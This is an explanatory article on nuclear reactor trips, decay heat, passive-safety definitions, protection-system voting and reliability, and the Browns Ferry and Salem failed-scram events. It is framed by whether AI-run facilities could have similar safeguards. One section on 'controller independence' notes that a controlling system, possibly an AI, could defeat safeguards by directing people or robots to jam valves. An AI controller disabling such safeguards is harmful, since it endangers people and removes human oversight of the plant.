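# Fail-safe reactor trips and passive shutdown, and whether AI-run facilities could have an equivalent

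## Shutdown, decay heat and what fail-safe means

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor's chain reaction, normally by inserting all of its control rods. The word goes back to the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose wiring diagram includes a line labeled "SCRAM". In many reactors an electric current holds the rods out of the core, so a power cut has the same effect as a shutdown command. Other protections need no command. Some cores produce less power as they heat up, and some cooling loops run on gravity and buoyancy. A plant with such features can reach a safe state, at least for a time, after its controller, power supply or operators have failed. Whether a facility run by an AI system, or an AI system itself, could have a similar safeguard depends on what these mechanisms do and which failures they don't cover.

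### Holding a chain reaction steady

A reactor makes its heat by fission. A neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, which splits into lighter nuclei, called fission products, and releases energy and an average of about 2.4 new neutrons. Some of those neutrons leak out of the core, and others are absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. When k equals 1, the power stays constant and the reactor is "critical", which is its normal running condition. The power rises when k is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

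Control rods change k because they contain materials such as boron or cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly. According to Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, operators start a reactor by lifting the rods slowly until the chain reaction can just sustain itself. They withdraw the rods further as the uranium-235 runs down and neutron-absorbing fission products build up. A scram inserts all the rods at once and takes k well below 1. Engineers measure how far a reactor is from steady running as reactivity, (k − 1)/k. Power is constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative.

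None of this would be manageable if every neutron appeared at the moment of fission. More than 99% of them do, within about a ten-trillionth of a second, and these are the prompt neutrons. In a typical water-moderated reactor a prompt neutron needs only about 0.00005 seconds to slow down, enter another nucleus and split it. The small remainder, the delayed neutrons, come from certain fission products, such as bromine-87, that must first undergo radioactive decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993), a training handbook, sorts these fission products into six groups with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. For uranium-235 the delayed neutrons make up only 0.65% of the total, but they take about 12.5 seconds on average, and that is long enough to dominate the mean time between one generation of neutrons and the next:

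0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.0813 s

The delayed neutrons therefore stretch the average generation more than 1,600-fold. If k rises slightly, to 1.001, the power doubles in 693 generations. Nave calculates that, with a generation time of 0.001 seconds, this takes 0.69 seconds on prompt neutrons alone and about 64 seconds when delayed neutrons are included. In BYU's *Lecture 19 notes*, a neutron lifetime of 0.00021 seconds gives a 117-fold rise in one second without delayed neutrons and a 1.2% rise with them. The exact figures depend on the assumed lifetime, but in both examples motors and people can keep up with the change only because of the delayed neutrons.

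This protection ends at a reactivity of one dollar, which equals the delayed fraction of the neutrons. Below one dollar, the chain reaction can't grow without waiting for delayed neutrons. At one dollar, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, a condition called prompt critical. A dollar is about 0.0065 in a uranium-235 core and about 0.0021 in a plutonium-239 core, so the same disturbance uses up about three times as much of the margin in the plutonium core.

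Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example with a reactivity of $1.71 and a neutron lifetime of 60 millionths of a second. If nothing intervened, the neutron population and power would grow about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second. Control rods take seconds to fall, so they cannot stop such a rise. Some TRIGA research reactors still exceed one dollar deliberately, because their fuel loses reactivity as it heats, which ends the pulse without outside action.

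### The heat that a scram leaves behind

When the rods go in, fission power drops steeply and then declines more slowly, because delayed neutrons slow a fall in power as well as a rise. The longest-lived group of nuclei that emit these neutrons has a half-life of about 56 seconds, so within minutes fission produces very little power. The fission products already in the fuel remain radioactive and keep giving off decay heat, which the control rods cannot affect.

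Protecting a reactor therefore requires both stopping the chain reaction and removing the decay heat for as long as it could damage the fuel. Doing one does not guarantee the other. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the safety devices shut the reactor down within 9 seconds of the event that began the accident, as Nave notes, but the core still partly melted over the following hours for lack of cooling.

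A simple approximation, which usually carries the names of the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, shows the size of the second task. The heat from a single fission fades roughly as time to the power −1.2. Adding up the contributions of all the fissions during a period of steady operation gives

P/P0 = 0.066 [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

where P is the decay heat, P0 the reactor's power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds.

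If a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, is shut down after a year at full power, T is about 31.6 million seconds. One second after shutdown, the formula gives about 6% of full power, or about 190 megawatts. After an hour it gives 1.1%, or 32 megawatts, and after a day 0.5%, or 14 megawatts. A week later the core still produces over 7 megawatts. Over the first day, the decay heat adds up to about nine minutes of running at full power, enough to boil away more than 700 tonnes of water already at boiling point. This is why the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) stresses that nobody can switch a reactor off completely. Even 1% of full power at a plant this size is 30 megawatts.

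The second term in the brackets accounts for how long the reactor ran before shutdown. If the same reactor had run for only one hour, its decay heat an hour after shutdown would be about 5 megawatts instead of 32, because few of the longer-lived fission products would have accumulated.

The formula is accurate enough for this kind of reasoning but not for licensing a plant. It breaks down as t approaches zero, where it predicts infinite heat. Hokkaido University (2025) teaches it as the Borst-Wheeler formula, for times longer than a second, and found good agreement with a simulation that followed 1,300 fission products in uranium fuel. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* reports that the constants in such formulas vary by several percent between textbooks, and that the results tend to overestimate measured heat, though by no more than a factor of two. It also notes that neither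 of the Way and Wigner papers that a standard handbook cites for the formula appears to contain it. For detailed work, engineers use an American Nuclear Society standard. Argonne National Laboratory's *Decay Heat* explains that this standard replaces the single power law with a sum of 23 exponential terms for each of four fissionable isotopes.

### Fail-safe, passive and inherent

A lathe is harmless once it loses power and stops, but a reactor that loses power may stop its chain reaction and still need cooling for days to remove decay heat. By the 1980s, reactor designers were describing their solutions to this problem as "passive" or "inherently safe", often without definitions or with conflicting ones. Specialists met in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to clarify the terms, and their work became the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The IAEA's *Terms for Describing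 Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) still calls the 1991 document the most common reference for classifying passive systems.

The drafters' "sanity test" was that no definition could allow anyone to call the Three Mile Island or Chernobyl plant inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents.

A component is fail-safe with respect to a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. If a pump stops and a spare takes over, the plant may still be safe, but the pump is not fail-safe because safety depends on the backup. The IAEA drafters held that the term has no meaning until someone states the failure and the situation, since a system can be fail-safe against one fault and vulnerable to another. For example, rods that hang from electromagnets are fail-safe against a loss of current, but not against a warped channel that stops them halfway or an electrical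 fault that keeps the current flowing.

A passive component needs no external input to operate. A passive system consists entirely of such components, or uses active ones in a very limited way to start a process that then runs by itself. The Västerås draft had excluded components with moving parts. This led to a dispute over check valves, flaps that let fluid through in only one direction, because some members doubted that they were reliable enough to be called passive. The group instead based the definition on external inputs, so that "passive" would describe how a device works, not how reliable it is. Passive devices avoid some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who does nothing, but they remain vulnerable to mechanical and structural failure and, in the document's words, to "willful human interference".

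An inherent safety characteristic removes a hazard through the choice of materials or design concept. A plant that contains nothing combustible, for example, is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. The IAEA treats such a characteristic as equivalent to absolute safety with respect to that one hazard, and therefore advises against calling a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe". To meet that standard, a plant would have to eliminate its fission products and their decay heat, its excess reactivity, and any possible release of energy from high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions. The agency judged this impossible for a power reactor of practical size.

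The grace period is how long a plant stays safe after an accident without human action. Like "fail-safe", the term needs stated conditions, including which accidents it covers and how much radiation may escape in the meantime. Marketing has tended to prefer "walkaway safe". The 1991 document recommends avoiding that phrase because the public might conclude that the staff may leave, and the IAEA repeated the advice in 2023. Stating a grace period of, say, three days conveys the same merit and also shows that the protection is limited in time.

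Safety devices vary in how passive they are. Each needs a signal or a change in conditions to start it, a force to move it into its safe state, and a way to stay there. The more of these a device provides itself, the higher its category of passivity.

| Category | Moving fluid | Moving parts | Outside signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | The metal cladding that seals in the fuel |
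| B | Yes | No | No | Water circulating by natural convection through a heat exchanger in a pool |
| C | Sometimes | Yes | No | A spring-loaded relief valve that opens under excess pressure |
| D | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, to start | Control rods that fall by gravity after a trip signal |

The ordinary scram belongs to the lowest category because, although gravity inserts the rods, instruments must first detect the trouble and a trip circuit must release them. The IAEA calls this "passive execution/active initiation" and attaches conditions to it. The energy to start the process must come from a store such as a battery or a tank of compressed gas, no valve involved may need to move more than once, and the process may not depend on a person to start it.

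A low category does not mean that a system is worse. The drafters insisted that passivity does not guarantee that a safety feature is reliable, or even adequate for its job, and that active systems allow much more precise control during an accident. A category B loop has no motor to break, but the forces driving it are weak, and many passive plants rely on at least one active valve to start such a loop.

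### Independence from the controller

These categories rank safeguards by what they need in order to work, not by who can stop them. The 1991 document comes closest to addressing this with the term "foolproof", but its explanation covers only faulty actions that are "well-intentioned". Apart from an inherent characteristic, which by definition nothing can undo, none of its terms implies safety against an operator or control system that is working against the plant.

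A different property, controller independence, matters there. A safeguard is controller-independent if it acts without commands from the system that runs the plant, and if that system cannot stop it by issuing commands. The same test applies whether the controller is a control-room crew, conventional software or an AI system. A safeguard's IAEA category does not determine whether it passes. A category D scram can pass if the trip circuit has its own sensors and wiring and accepts no instruction from the controller to hold the rods up. A category B cooling loop driven by buoyancy alone fails if the controller can close a valve in the pipe.

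A safeguard that passes the test can still be defeated. A person with a wrench can jam a valve, and a controller that can send people or robots to do so can disable equipment it isn't wired to. The two questions to ask about every such mechanism are therefore which failures it covers and whether the controller can defeat it. For the ordinary scram, both answers depend on the circuit between the sensor and the rod.

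## How loss of power releases the control rods

Engineers call a protection circuit de-energize-to-trip if losing power causes it to shut the reactor down. American pressurized water reactors work this way. In a Westinghouse plant, 40 to 60 clusters of control rods hang from electromagnetic drives above the core. Motor-generator sets supply current to the drives through two large switches in series, called the reactor trip breakers. If either breaker opens, all the drives lose current and all the clusters fall into the core.

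### From a pressure reading to a falling rod

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, explains the sequence with a trip on high coolant pressure. Four sensors measure the pressure, each in a separate channel with its own wiring and power supply. Each channel feeds a bistable, an electronic switch that compares the reading with a fixed limit, here 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar). The bistable puts out a steady voltage until the reading reaches the limit, when the voltage drops to zero.

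That voltage energizes one relay in each of two duplicate sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. When the voltage disappears, each relay opens a contact in its train. If only one channel has tripped, current still flows through the other channels' contacts. When a second channel trips, no path remains, and each train stops supplying the undervoltage coil on its own trip breaker. In the newer, solid-state version of the system, a circuit board called the undervoltage driver card controls the supply to this coil.

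The coil holds a lever in place while it has current. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a similar manual for plants from another American manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, describes how a typical breaker opens. When the current stops, the coil releases the lever, which turns a shaft that frees a latch, and energy stored in the mechanism opens the breaker. This cuts power to the rod drives, which release the rods and let them drop.

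The electronics are the fastest part of this chain. Technicians test the solid-state logic with pulses that reach the undervoltage coil but are too short to move its armature. Regulatory time limits typically cover the whole electrical path, from the moment a reading crosses its trip threshold to the loss of rod power. At one plant with Combustion Engineering-type rods, the NRC's *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* allows 1.15 seconds for a pressure signal and 0.58 seconds for low coolant flow.

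The fall usually takes longer. Water in the narrow guide tube slows the rod, which would otherwise drop the 3.7 meters or so of a typical core in 0.9 seconds. A narrower section at the bottom, the dashpot, cushions the landing. The sample trace in AMS's *DRPI Automated Rod Drop Time Measurements* (2022), a brochure for test equipment, shows a rod reaching the bottom of the dashpot in under three seconds. Together these figures suggest that a full trip takes no more than about four seconds.

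The plant's ordinary control system can do little to interfere with a trip. It moves the rods with current that passes through the trip breakers, so it cannot hold them once a breaker opens. In the Westinghouse design, the control system shares some sensors with the protection system, but it receives their readings through one-way isolation amplifiers, which keep signals and short circuits on the control side from affecting the protection side. Combustion Engineering plants use separate sensors for the two systems.

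### Stored pressure in boiling water reactors

In most boiling water reactors the rods enter from below, so gravity would pull them out of the core. Water pressure has to drive them in, although loss of current still starts the process. NRC's *General Electric (GE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes a pair of scram valves for each rod, held shut by compressed air, and electrically held pilot valves that keep the air in. When the current stops, the pilot valves vent the air and the scram valves open. Water from an accumulator, a tank under gas pressure, then pushes the rod up into the core. A leak that empties the air line has the same effect as a trip signal.

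Such a rod needs stored pressure to push it in, and the water it displaces must drain into a tank. According to Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a high water level in the tank also trips the reactor, and this trip is set to act while the tank still has enough room for the water displaced by inserting the rods. The rods move more slowly than in a Westinghouse drop. At one plant, the NRC requires each rod to go from fully withdrawn to almost fully inserted in under 7 seconds.

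### A cut wire as a vote to trip

Engineers describe each channel as having a vote. Because zero volts means "trip", a broken wire, a blown fuse or an unplugged card counts as a vote to trip, just as excess pressure does. In the Westinghouse system, a technician can disconnect a bistable's output with a test switch, and the logic cannot distinguish this from a true trip. The design suits the most likely failure, which according to the NRC manual is a loss of input power.

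Losing one power supply does not necessarily shut down the reactor. Combustion Engineering plants power the protection system from four separate electrical buses. If one bus loses power, half of the trip breakers open, but current through the other half keeps the control rods up. Much of the logic then needs a trip signal from only one more channel, instead of two, to shut down the reactor.

An accident at Byron Unit 2 in Illinois on January 30, 2012 shows the value of monitoring voltage in several places. Atomic Insights' *What does the “open phase condition” petition mean for US nuclear plants?* recounts that an insulator broke and one of the three phases of the grid supply went open. The plant's voltage detection system produced no fault signal, but voltage also sagged on the lines that fed two of the four main coolant pumps, and this tripped the reactor about a second later. The *Westinghouse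 RPS System Description* lists low voltage on two of four pump lines among 16 typical trip signals, which also include high neutron levels, low coolant flow and a turbine trip.

A failed sensor, unlike a wire that loses power, does not always produce a vote to trip. If a pressure sensor fails and reads zero, its channel will vote to trip on low pressure but not on high pressure, because zero is below the high-pressure limit. Lochbaum describes a water-level sensor so badly calibrated that it trips only after the level has dropped below the fuel.

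Components can also stick in the energized state. The NRC's *NUREG/CR-5500, Vol. 2*, a study of Westinghouse protection systems from 1984 to 1995, counted up to 44 cases in about 56,000 demands in which a bistable failed to trip at its limit. The study calls these failures "non-fail-safe".

### Undervoltage and shunt trips

Each trip breaker has a second coil, the shunt trip coil, which normally carries no current and opens the breaker when the protection system energizes it from a 125-volt supply. Unlike the undervoltage trip, which works when power is lost, the shunt trip needs power to work.

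A shunt trip would be a poor sole means of stopping a reactor, since a dead battery would disable it without any visible effect. It is useful alongside the undervoltage coil because it can open a breaker whose undervoltage device is too worn to release. American plants originally used it only for manual trips from the control room. Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants made it automatic after the undervoltage devices failed at Salem Unit 1 in 1983.

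Either coil can fail. The NRC study found two failures of the undervoltage coil in 9,856 demands and up to eight of the shunt trip in 13,048. From these it estimated failure probabilities of 0.00025 and 0.00058. If the failures were independent, both coils would fail together about once in 7 million demands. But the coils share the breaker's latch and contacts, and a jam there would keep either from opening the breaker. The study found no such jam in 13,546 demands.

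Boiling water reactors can have a similar backup. In the advanced design described in NRC's *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, the protection system energizes valves that release the air from the line feeding the scram valves.

### How many votes to require

A reactor that tripped on any single vote would rarely miss a real emergency, but a false signal from one sensor would shut it down. Spurious trips interrupt electricity generation, strain equipment and leave the plant with decay heat to remove. Requiring more votes reduces spurious trips but makes it easier for failures to block a real one.

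The table compares four voting rules. The missed-trip column assumes that each channel has a 0.001 probability of failing to trip when needed, and that failures are independent.

| Rule | Failures that block a trip | Chance of a missed trip | False votes that trip the reactor | With one channel under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | Both channels | 1 in a million | Any one | If bypassed, one channel is left; if tripped, the reactor trips |
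| One-out-of-two taken twice | Both in the same pair | 2 in a million | One in each pair | If tripped, either sensor in the other pair trips the reactor |
| Two-out-of-three | Any two | 3 in a million | Any two | If tripped, one-out-of-two |
| Two-out-of-four | Any three | 4 in a billion | Any two | If tripped, one-out-of-three; if bypassed, two-out-of-three |

One-out-of-two-taken-twice logic is common in boiling water reactors. Sensors A and C form one pair, and B and D the other. Either sensor trips its own pair, and the reactor scrams when both pairs have tripped. A and B together can cause a scram, but A and C can't. If A and C both fail to respond, no scram occurs, even though B and D work. A two-out-of-four system would still scram after any two such failures.

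Designs also differ in which votes they count together. In the boiling water arrangement that Lochbaum describes, a vote for high reactor pressure in one pair and a vote for high containment pressure in the other produce a scram. Combustion Engineering logic combines votes only for the same measurement. In the NRC manual's example of a leaking steam generator, one channel detects high containment pressure and another detects low steam pressure, but the reactor trips only when a third channel also detects low steam pressure. Requiring matching votes prevents unrelated faults from causing a trip, but confirmation takes longer.

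The fourth channel is useful mainly because equipment needs testing while the reactor runs. With three channels, technicians usually test one by putting it into the tripped state, and during the test a single false signal from another channel can shut the plant down. With four, they can bypass one and still have a two-out-of-three system. The fourth channel also guards against a sensor fault that both disturbs the plant through the control system and disables one protection channel. If another channel then fails, the remaining two can still trip the reactor.

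Bypassing a channel makes it more likely that a trip signal will be blocked. Until 1986, Westinghouse plants tested channels monthly, with the channel under test in the tripped state. Westinghouse then obtained approval for quarterly tests in bypass. By the NRC study's estimates, the chance that a shared cause will disable enough high-pressure bistables to block their trip signal is about 12 in a million with four channels working and 42 in a million with one in bypass.

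### Why more channels stop helping

With four independent channels, each with a failure probability of 0.001, a two-out-of-four system misses a trip if three or four of them fail:

4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

That is 4 in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four at once, such as a technician setting every bistable to the same wrong limit. The probability of this common-cause failure is

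0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or 5 in 100,000, which is 12,500 times the independent figure. A fifth or sixth channel of the same kind would barely change it, because the same mistake would disable that channel too.

Five percent is a little pessimistic for the Westinghouse system, for which the study generally found shares of 0.2% to 4%. Even at 0.2%, the probability in the example is 2 in a million, which is 500 times what it would be if the channels failed independently. The number of channels therefore matters much less than how much they have in common.

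### The reliability of American protection systems

The same Westinghouse study found no complete failure of a protection system in 1,845 unplanned trips over about 544 reactor-years. The study period began in 1984, so it leaves out the Salem failures, after which the industry modified the breakers. Even with no failures, 1,845 trips are too few to establish a very low failure rate. They support an estimate of 270 failures per million demands, with an upper bound of about 1,000. Also counting 3,262 routine tests as demands lowers the estimate to 98 per million.

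The analysts built a fault tree, a model of every combination of component failures that would defeat the system, using failure rates from plant records. They counted the system as having failed if ten or more rod clusters did not go fully in. The result depends on this threshold, which other analyses had set at two or three clusters. An NRC report from 1978 indicated that one Westinghouse reactor would shut down after most disturbances even with 25 clusters stuck.

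The NRC published similar studies for all four American manufacturers. The figures below come from its *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*. The ranges for Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox each cover different designs.

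| Manufacturer | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | With a manual trip as backup | Share from common causes | Main contributors without a manual trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (analog channels) | 22 | 5.5 | About 95% | Undervoltage driver cards (46%) |
| General Electric | 5.8 | 2.6 | Almost 100% | Sensor channels (58%), hydraulic units (32%) |
| Combustion Engineering | 6.5–7.5 | 1.6–5.7 | About 99% | Trip relays and, in most designs, breaker mechanics |
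| Babcock & Wilcox | 0.78–1.6 | 0.0087–0.84 | Over 99% | Rods, in the Davis-Besse design |

The Westinghouse estimate of 22 per million means one failure in about 45,000 demands. At the study's rate of 3.4 unplanned trips a year, a single reactor would take roughly 13,000 years to have that many demands. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of 5.8 to 57 per million. The lowest Babcock & Wilcox figure, under one in 100 million, comes entirely from the model, and no feasible amount of operating experience could confirm it.

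Common causes account for nearly all the risk in all four studies, as the worked example would suggest. A Westinghouse plant has only one undervoltage driver card in each train, and if both fail to respond, neither breaker receives an automatic trip signal. This happened in 1989, when maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant that was already shut down. Staff found the fault before restarting, and the manufacturer later changed the card's design. A manual trip bypasses the cards, so it cuts the estimated failure rate by about three-quarters.

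A manual trip helps less in General Electric reactors, because the operator's command still has to act through the same pilot valves. In 1984 the wrong seating material affected all of these valves at one plant. According to the study, testing a tenth of the rods every four months, as required, caught problems of this type before they became catastrophic.

Across all the manufacturers, about 80% of common-cause events in these systems came from ordinary wear or parts that had drifted out of specification, and these usually left components degraded but still working. Design and manufacturing errors accounted for 7% and human error for another 6%. Tests and routine inspections found most component failures. In the Combustion Engineering study, only two were found during real trips.

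Babcock & Wilcox's Oconee design had the lowest estimated failure rate because its two trip methods act on separate groups of rods. The trip breakers drop one group, and an electronic circuit drops another by shutting off the devices that feed current to the rods' drives. At Davis-Besse, both methods act on all the rods, so a problem that jams the rods can defeat both. The estimated failure rate there is twice as high.

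### Why emergency cooling waits for a signal

The same protection system trips the reactor and starts the emergency cooling. Losing power triggers the trip, but the cooling circuits need power to act. In a Westinghouse plant, the logic energizes master relays, which energize further relays that start pumps and move valves.

A dropped control rod stays in the core without power, but an emergency pump that starts on loss of power will stop again unless another supply takes over. Emergency cooling also takes longer to act than a reactor trip. For a low-pressure signal in a steam line, NRC's *Engineered Safety Features Response Times* sets a limit of 3 seconds for the trip and 13 to 23 seconds for the injection of emergency cooling water.

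The other reason is that a false start can do harm. A mistaken trip puts the chain reaction in its safe state, but a mistaken injection can overfill the cooling system of a pressurized water reactor and force relief valves open. In a boiling water reactor, the cold water makes the core more reactive and raises its power. A safety report published by the NRC lists the accidental start of a high-pressure injection pump among the events that a plant must be able to withstand, along with the mistaken withdrawal of a control rod.

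Designers of energize-to-actuate circuits therefore accept a higher risk of missing a real demand in exchange for fewer false starts. The circuits also need a different kind of testing, because a broken coil would otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed. Technicians apply a voltage to each relay coil that is high enough to prove the circuit is complete but too low to move the relay.

American rules require a protection system that loses power to go either to a safe state or to one that its designers have shown to be acceptable for some other reason. Choosing that state is harder for a valve than for a control rod, because closing a valve may contain a leak or cut off cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in 2011, isolation logic responded to the loss of power by closing off a cooling system that the reactor needed.

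## Browns Ferry, Salem and the rule on failed scrams

An anticipated transient without scram (ATWS) is a disturbance that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater or grid power, in which the control rods fail to insert. American regulators and reactor manufacturers had argued about the danger since the late 1960s, and two failures changed the argument. At Browns Ferry in 1980, the trip circuit worked, but many of the rods stopped partway. At Salem in 1983, the logic signaled a trip, but both breakers stayed closed.

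### Browns Ferry Unit 3, June 28, 1980

Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama is a General Electric boiling water reactor with 185 control rods. Its operators were shutting it down to repair a leak in the feedwater piping. They reduced power to about a third and then, as usual, finished with a manual scram. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but 76 rods on the east side stopped partway, some almost fully withdrawn.

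The electrical part of the scram system worked. Each rod has a blue light that comes on only when both of its scram valves are open, and NRC inspectors learned that the operators had seen all of these lights on. The failure was hydraulic. Each rod is attached to a piston. One scram valve admits high-pressure water below the piston, and the other lets the water above it escape into a set of pipes called the scram discharge volume. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, explains that the pressure below must exceed the pressure above by at least 550 pounds per square inch (38 bar), so the discharge pipes have to be nearly empty when the scram begins.

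A full stroke of one rod expels about 2.8 liters of water. The pipes can hold about 12.5 liters per rod, which leaves room for water that leaks past the piston seals. But the rods on the east side shared one set of pipes, which was already mostly full. Lanik estimated the remaining space at about 150 liters, or 1.6 liters for each of the 92 or so drives that emptied into it. The rods moved until the pressures above and below the pistons were equal, then settled into the nearest notch.

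A scram also closes the vents and drains on the discharge pipes to keep reactor water from escaping. This trapped the water in the pipes, so the operators had to cancel the scram, wait for some of it to drain, and scram again.

| Scram | Time (a.m.) | Draining time beforehand | Rods still partly out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, manual | 1:31:16 | None | 76 |
| Second, manual | 1:37:20 | 94 seconds | 59 |
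| Third, manual | 1:39:12 | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth, automatic | 1:45:17 | 160 seconds | 0 |

The rods moved roughly in proportion to the draining time. An operator had bypassed the high-water-level trip to cancel the earlier scrams, and the fourth scram was automatic only because the operator switched that trip back on. According to the inspectors, a manual scram at that moment would have worked as well.

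The operators had also tried to drive the rods in individually. An interlock that enforces the permitted sequence of rod movements at low power prevented this, because so many rods were already out of sequence. The plant had no emergency procedure for a partial scram. The core as a whole appears to have been subcritical from the first scram onward, although the inspectors could not rule out small critical regions on the east side.

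### Why the instruments missed the water

The high-water-level trip should have acted before the discharge pipes filled, but its float switches were in a separate tank on the west side. Water from the eastern pipes reached this tank through about 46 meters of two-inch pipe that dropped only half a meter, and the tank emptied through a short pipe of the same width. Lanik concluded that water could leave the tank as fast as it arrived, so the discharge pipes could fill without setting off the switches, even with every drain open.

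Nobody established where the water had come from. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns the plant, cut the drain line open at six places and found no blockage. Lanik thought that the first scram or the later dismantling might have cleared a blockage. More sensor channels in the trip logic would have made no difference, since every rod on that side needed the same pipes to be empty. Lanik's office also found that a single blockage on the west side could fill both sets of pipes and disable all the rods.

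The investigation then found that a partial loss of compressed air could defeat the fail-safe part of the design. A complete loss scrams the reactor, but if the pressure falls only partway, the scram valves can drift slightly open and leak water into the discharge pipes without moving the rods. A leak of 2 gallons (7.6 liters) a minute at each of the 185 drives would fill the whole 600-gallon volume in under two minutes, and a scram after that would fail.

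In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to add an automatic scram on low air pressure, which releases the remaining air before the pipes can fill. The permanent changes also included better connections between the discharge pipes and the tank, so that water would reach the switches in time. Plants had until December 1983 to make these changes.

### Salem Unit 1, February 22 and 25, 1983

Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, was returning to power after refueling. On the evening of February 22, at 20% power, operators tried to switch between electrical supplies and lost one of them. This stopped a coolant pump and cut power to the controls of the only feedwater pump in use. At 9:56 p.m. the water in one steam generator fell to its trip level, and the protection system signaled both breakers to open, but neither did. A supervisor had ordered a manual trip at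 about the same time, and the manual signal came 3.6 seconds after the automatic one, according to the NRC's account to Senator Joseph Biden that June.

The crew believed the automatic trip had worked. Staff reviewed a computer printout that listed the events in order, but they did not examine the intervals between them. They restarted the reactor the next day.

At 12:21 a.m. on February 25, with the reactor at 12% power, a low water level again produced a trip signal, and both breakers again stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later. Technicians traced the failure to the breakers' undervoltage attachments. The company discovered the earlier failure only on February 26, when questions from the NRC led it to reread the first printout. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, by the NRC's office for analyzing operating data, calls this the first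 time that an American commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

The attachments had stuck because of friction. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists dirt, corrosion, worn latches and a lack of lubrication as contributors, and gives wear from frequent use as the most probable cause. The plant tested the breakers every week, which may have contributed to the wear. The testing also gave little warning, since both breakers had opened properly on February 20, two days before they failed.

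In 1974, after a failure at another plant, Westinghouse had issued bulletins recommending maintenance for these breakers, but Salem's owner said it was unaware of them. The owner did no preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983. Staff then classified the work as unrelated to safety, and the Westinghouse representative who supervised it did not know about the bulletins either. The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had identified the underlying causes.

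Having two breakers gave little protection because the same neglect affected both. The manual trip worked because the button also energized the shunt coils. At Salem only a person could energize them, so a plant without a crew would have had no second way to open the breakers. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) addressed this by requiring an automatic shunt trip.

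### What happens if the rods stay out

Both Salem failures happened at low power. At full power, the worst expected disturbance for this type of reactor is a complete loss of feedwater. The steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor coolant, begin to boil dry. The coolant heats up and expands into the pressurizer, a tank that normally keeps the pressure steady, until the tank's relief valves open.

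The NRC told Biden that at a plant like Salem, a manual scram within 30 seconds would prevent any appreciable rise in pressure. After about 90 seconds, a scram would do little to lower the peak pressure. The operators' last resorts included pushing a button on the breakers themselves, which were two floors below and about a minute away.

Coolant pressure in a typical plant of this design would reach an estimated peak of 3,650 pounds per square inch (psi), or 252 bar, if there were no scram and the turbine kept drawing steam. Above about 3,200 psi, valves needed for emergency cooling may deform permanently. NRC's *Issue 75* also warns that the coolant system could rupture. Tripping the turbine 30 seconds into the event would reduce the peak to about 2,700 psi, even if the rods never moved, because the steam generators would lose their water more slowly.

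These estimates depend on the moderator temperature coefficient, the change in reactivity for each degree the water warms. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons cause most of the fission in these reactors. Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so power falls. The NRC's analysis used a coefficient of −0.00008 per degree Fahrenheit. At that value, warming the water by 50°F (28°C) would remove 0.004 of reactivity, or about 60 cents.

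The effect is weaker early in a fuel cycle, when the coolant contains more dissolved boron. Boron absorbs neutrons, and some of it leaves the core as the water expands, partly cancelling the loss of reactivity. Salem 1 was at this stage when its breakers failed. The NRC chose its value for the coefficient so that the real one would be at least as protective 95% of the time.

In a boiling water reactor, the same property of water can make a disturbance worse. If the valves to the turbine close suddenly, pressure rises and collapses steam bubbles in the core. The denser water slows more neutrons, and power may briefly reach about twice its normal maximum before relief valves lower the pressure. Stopping the recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, lets bubbles build up again and brings power down to about 30% within a minute or so.

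That is still far too much heat for a plant cut off from its turbine. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 30% is 900 megawatts, about 28 times the decay heat one hour after a successful scram. The relief valves send the steam into a pool inside the containment, which cannot absorb heat at that rate for long. If the rods stay stuck, operators have to pump in a boron solution to stop the reaction.

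### The dispute over the risk

The industry mainly objected that a failed scram was too unlikely to justify the cost of preparing for it. Regulators had published their first position in 1973, and the NRC later acknowledged that it had been controversial ever since. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts that estimates of the failure rate in the 1970s ranged from as high as one in a thousand per reactor-year to well below one in a million.

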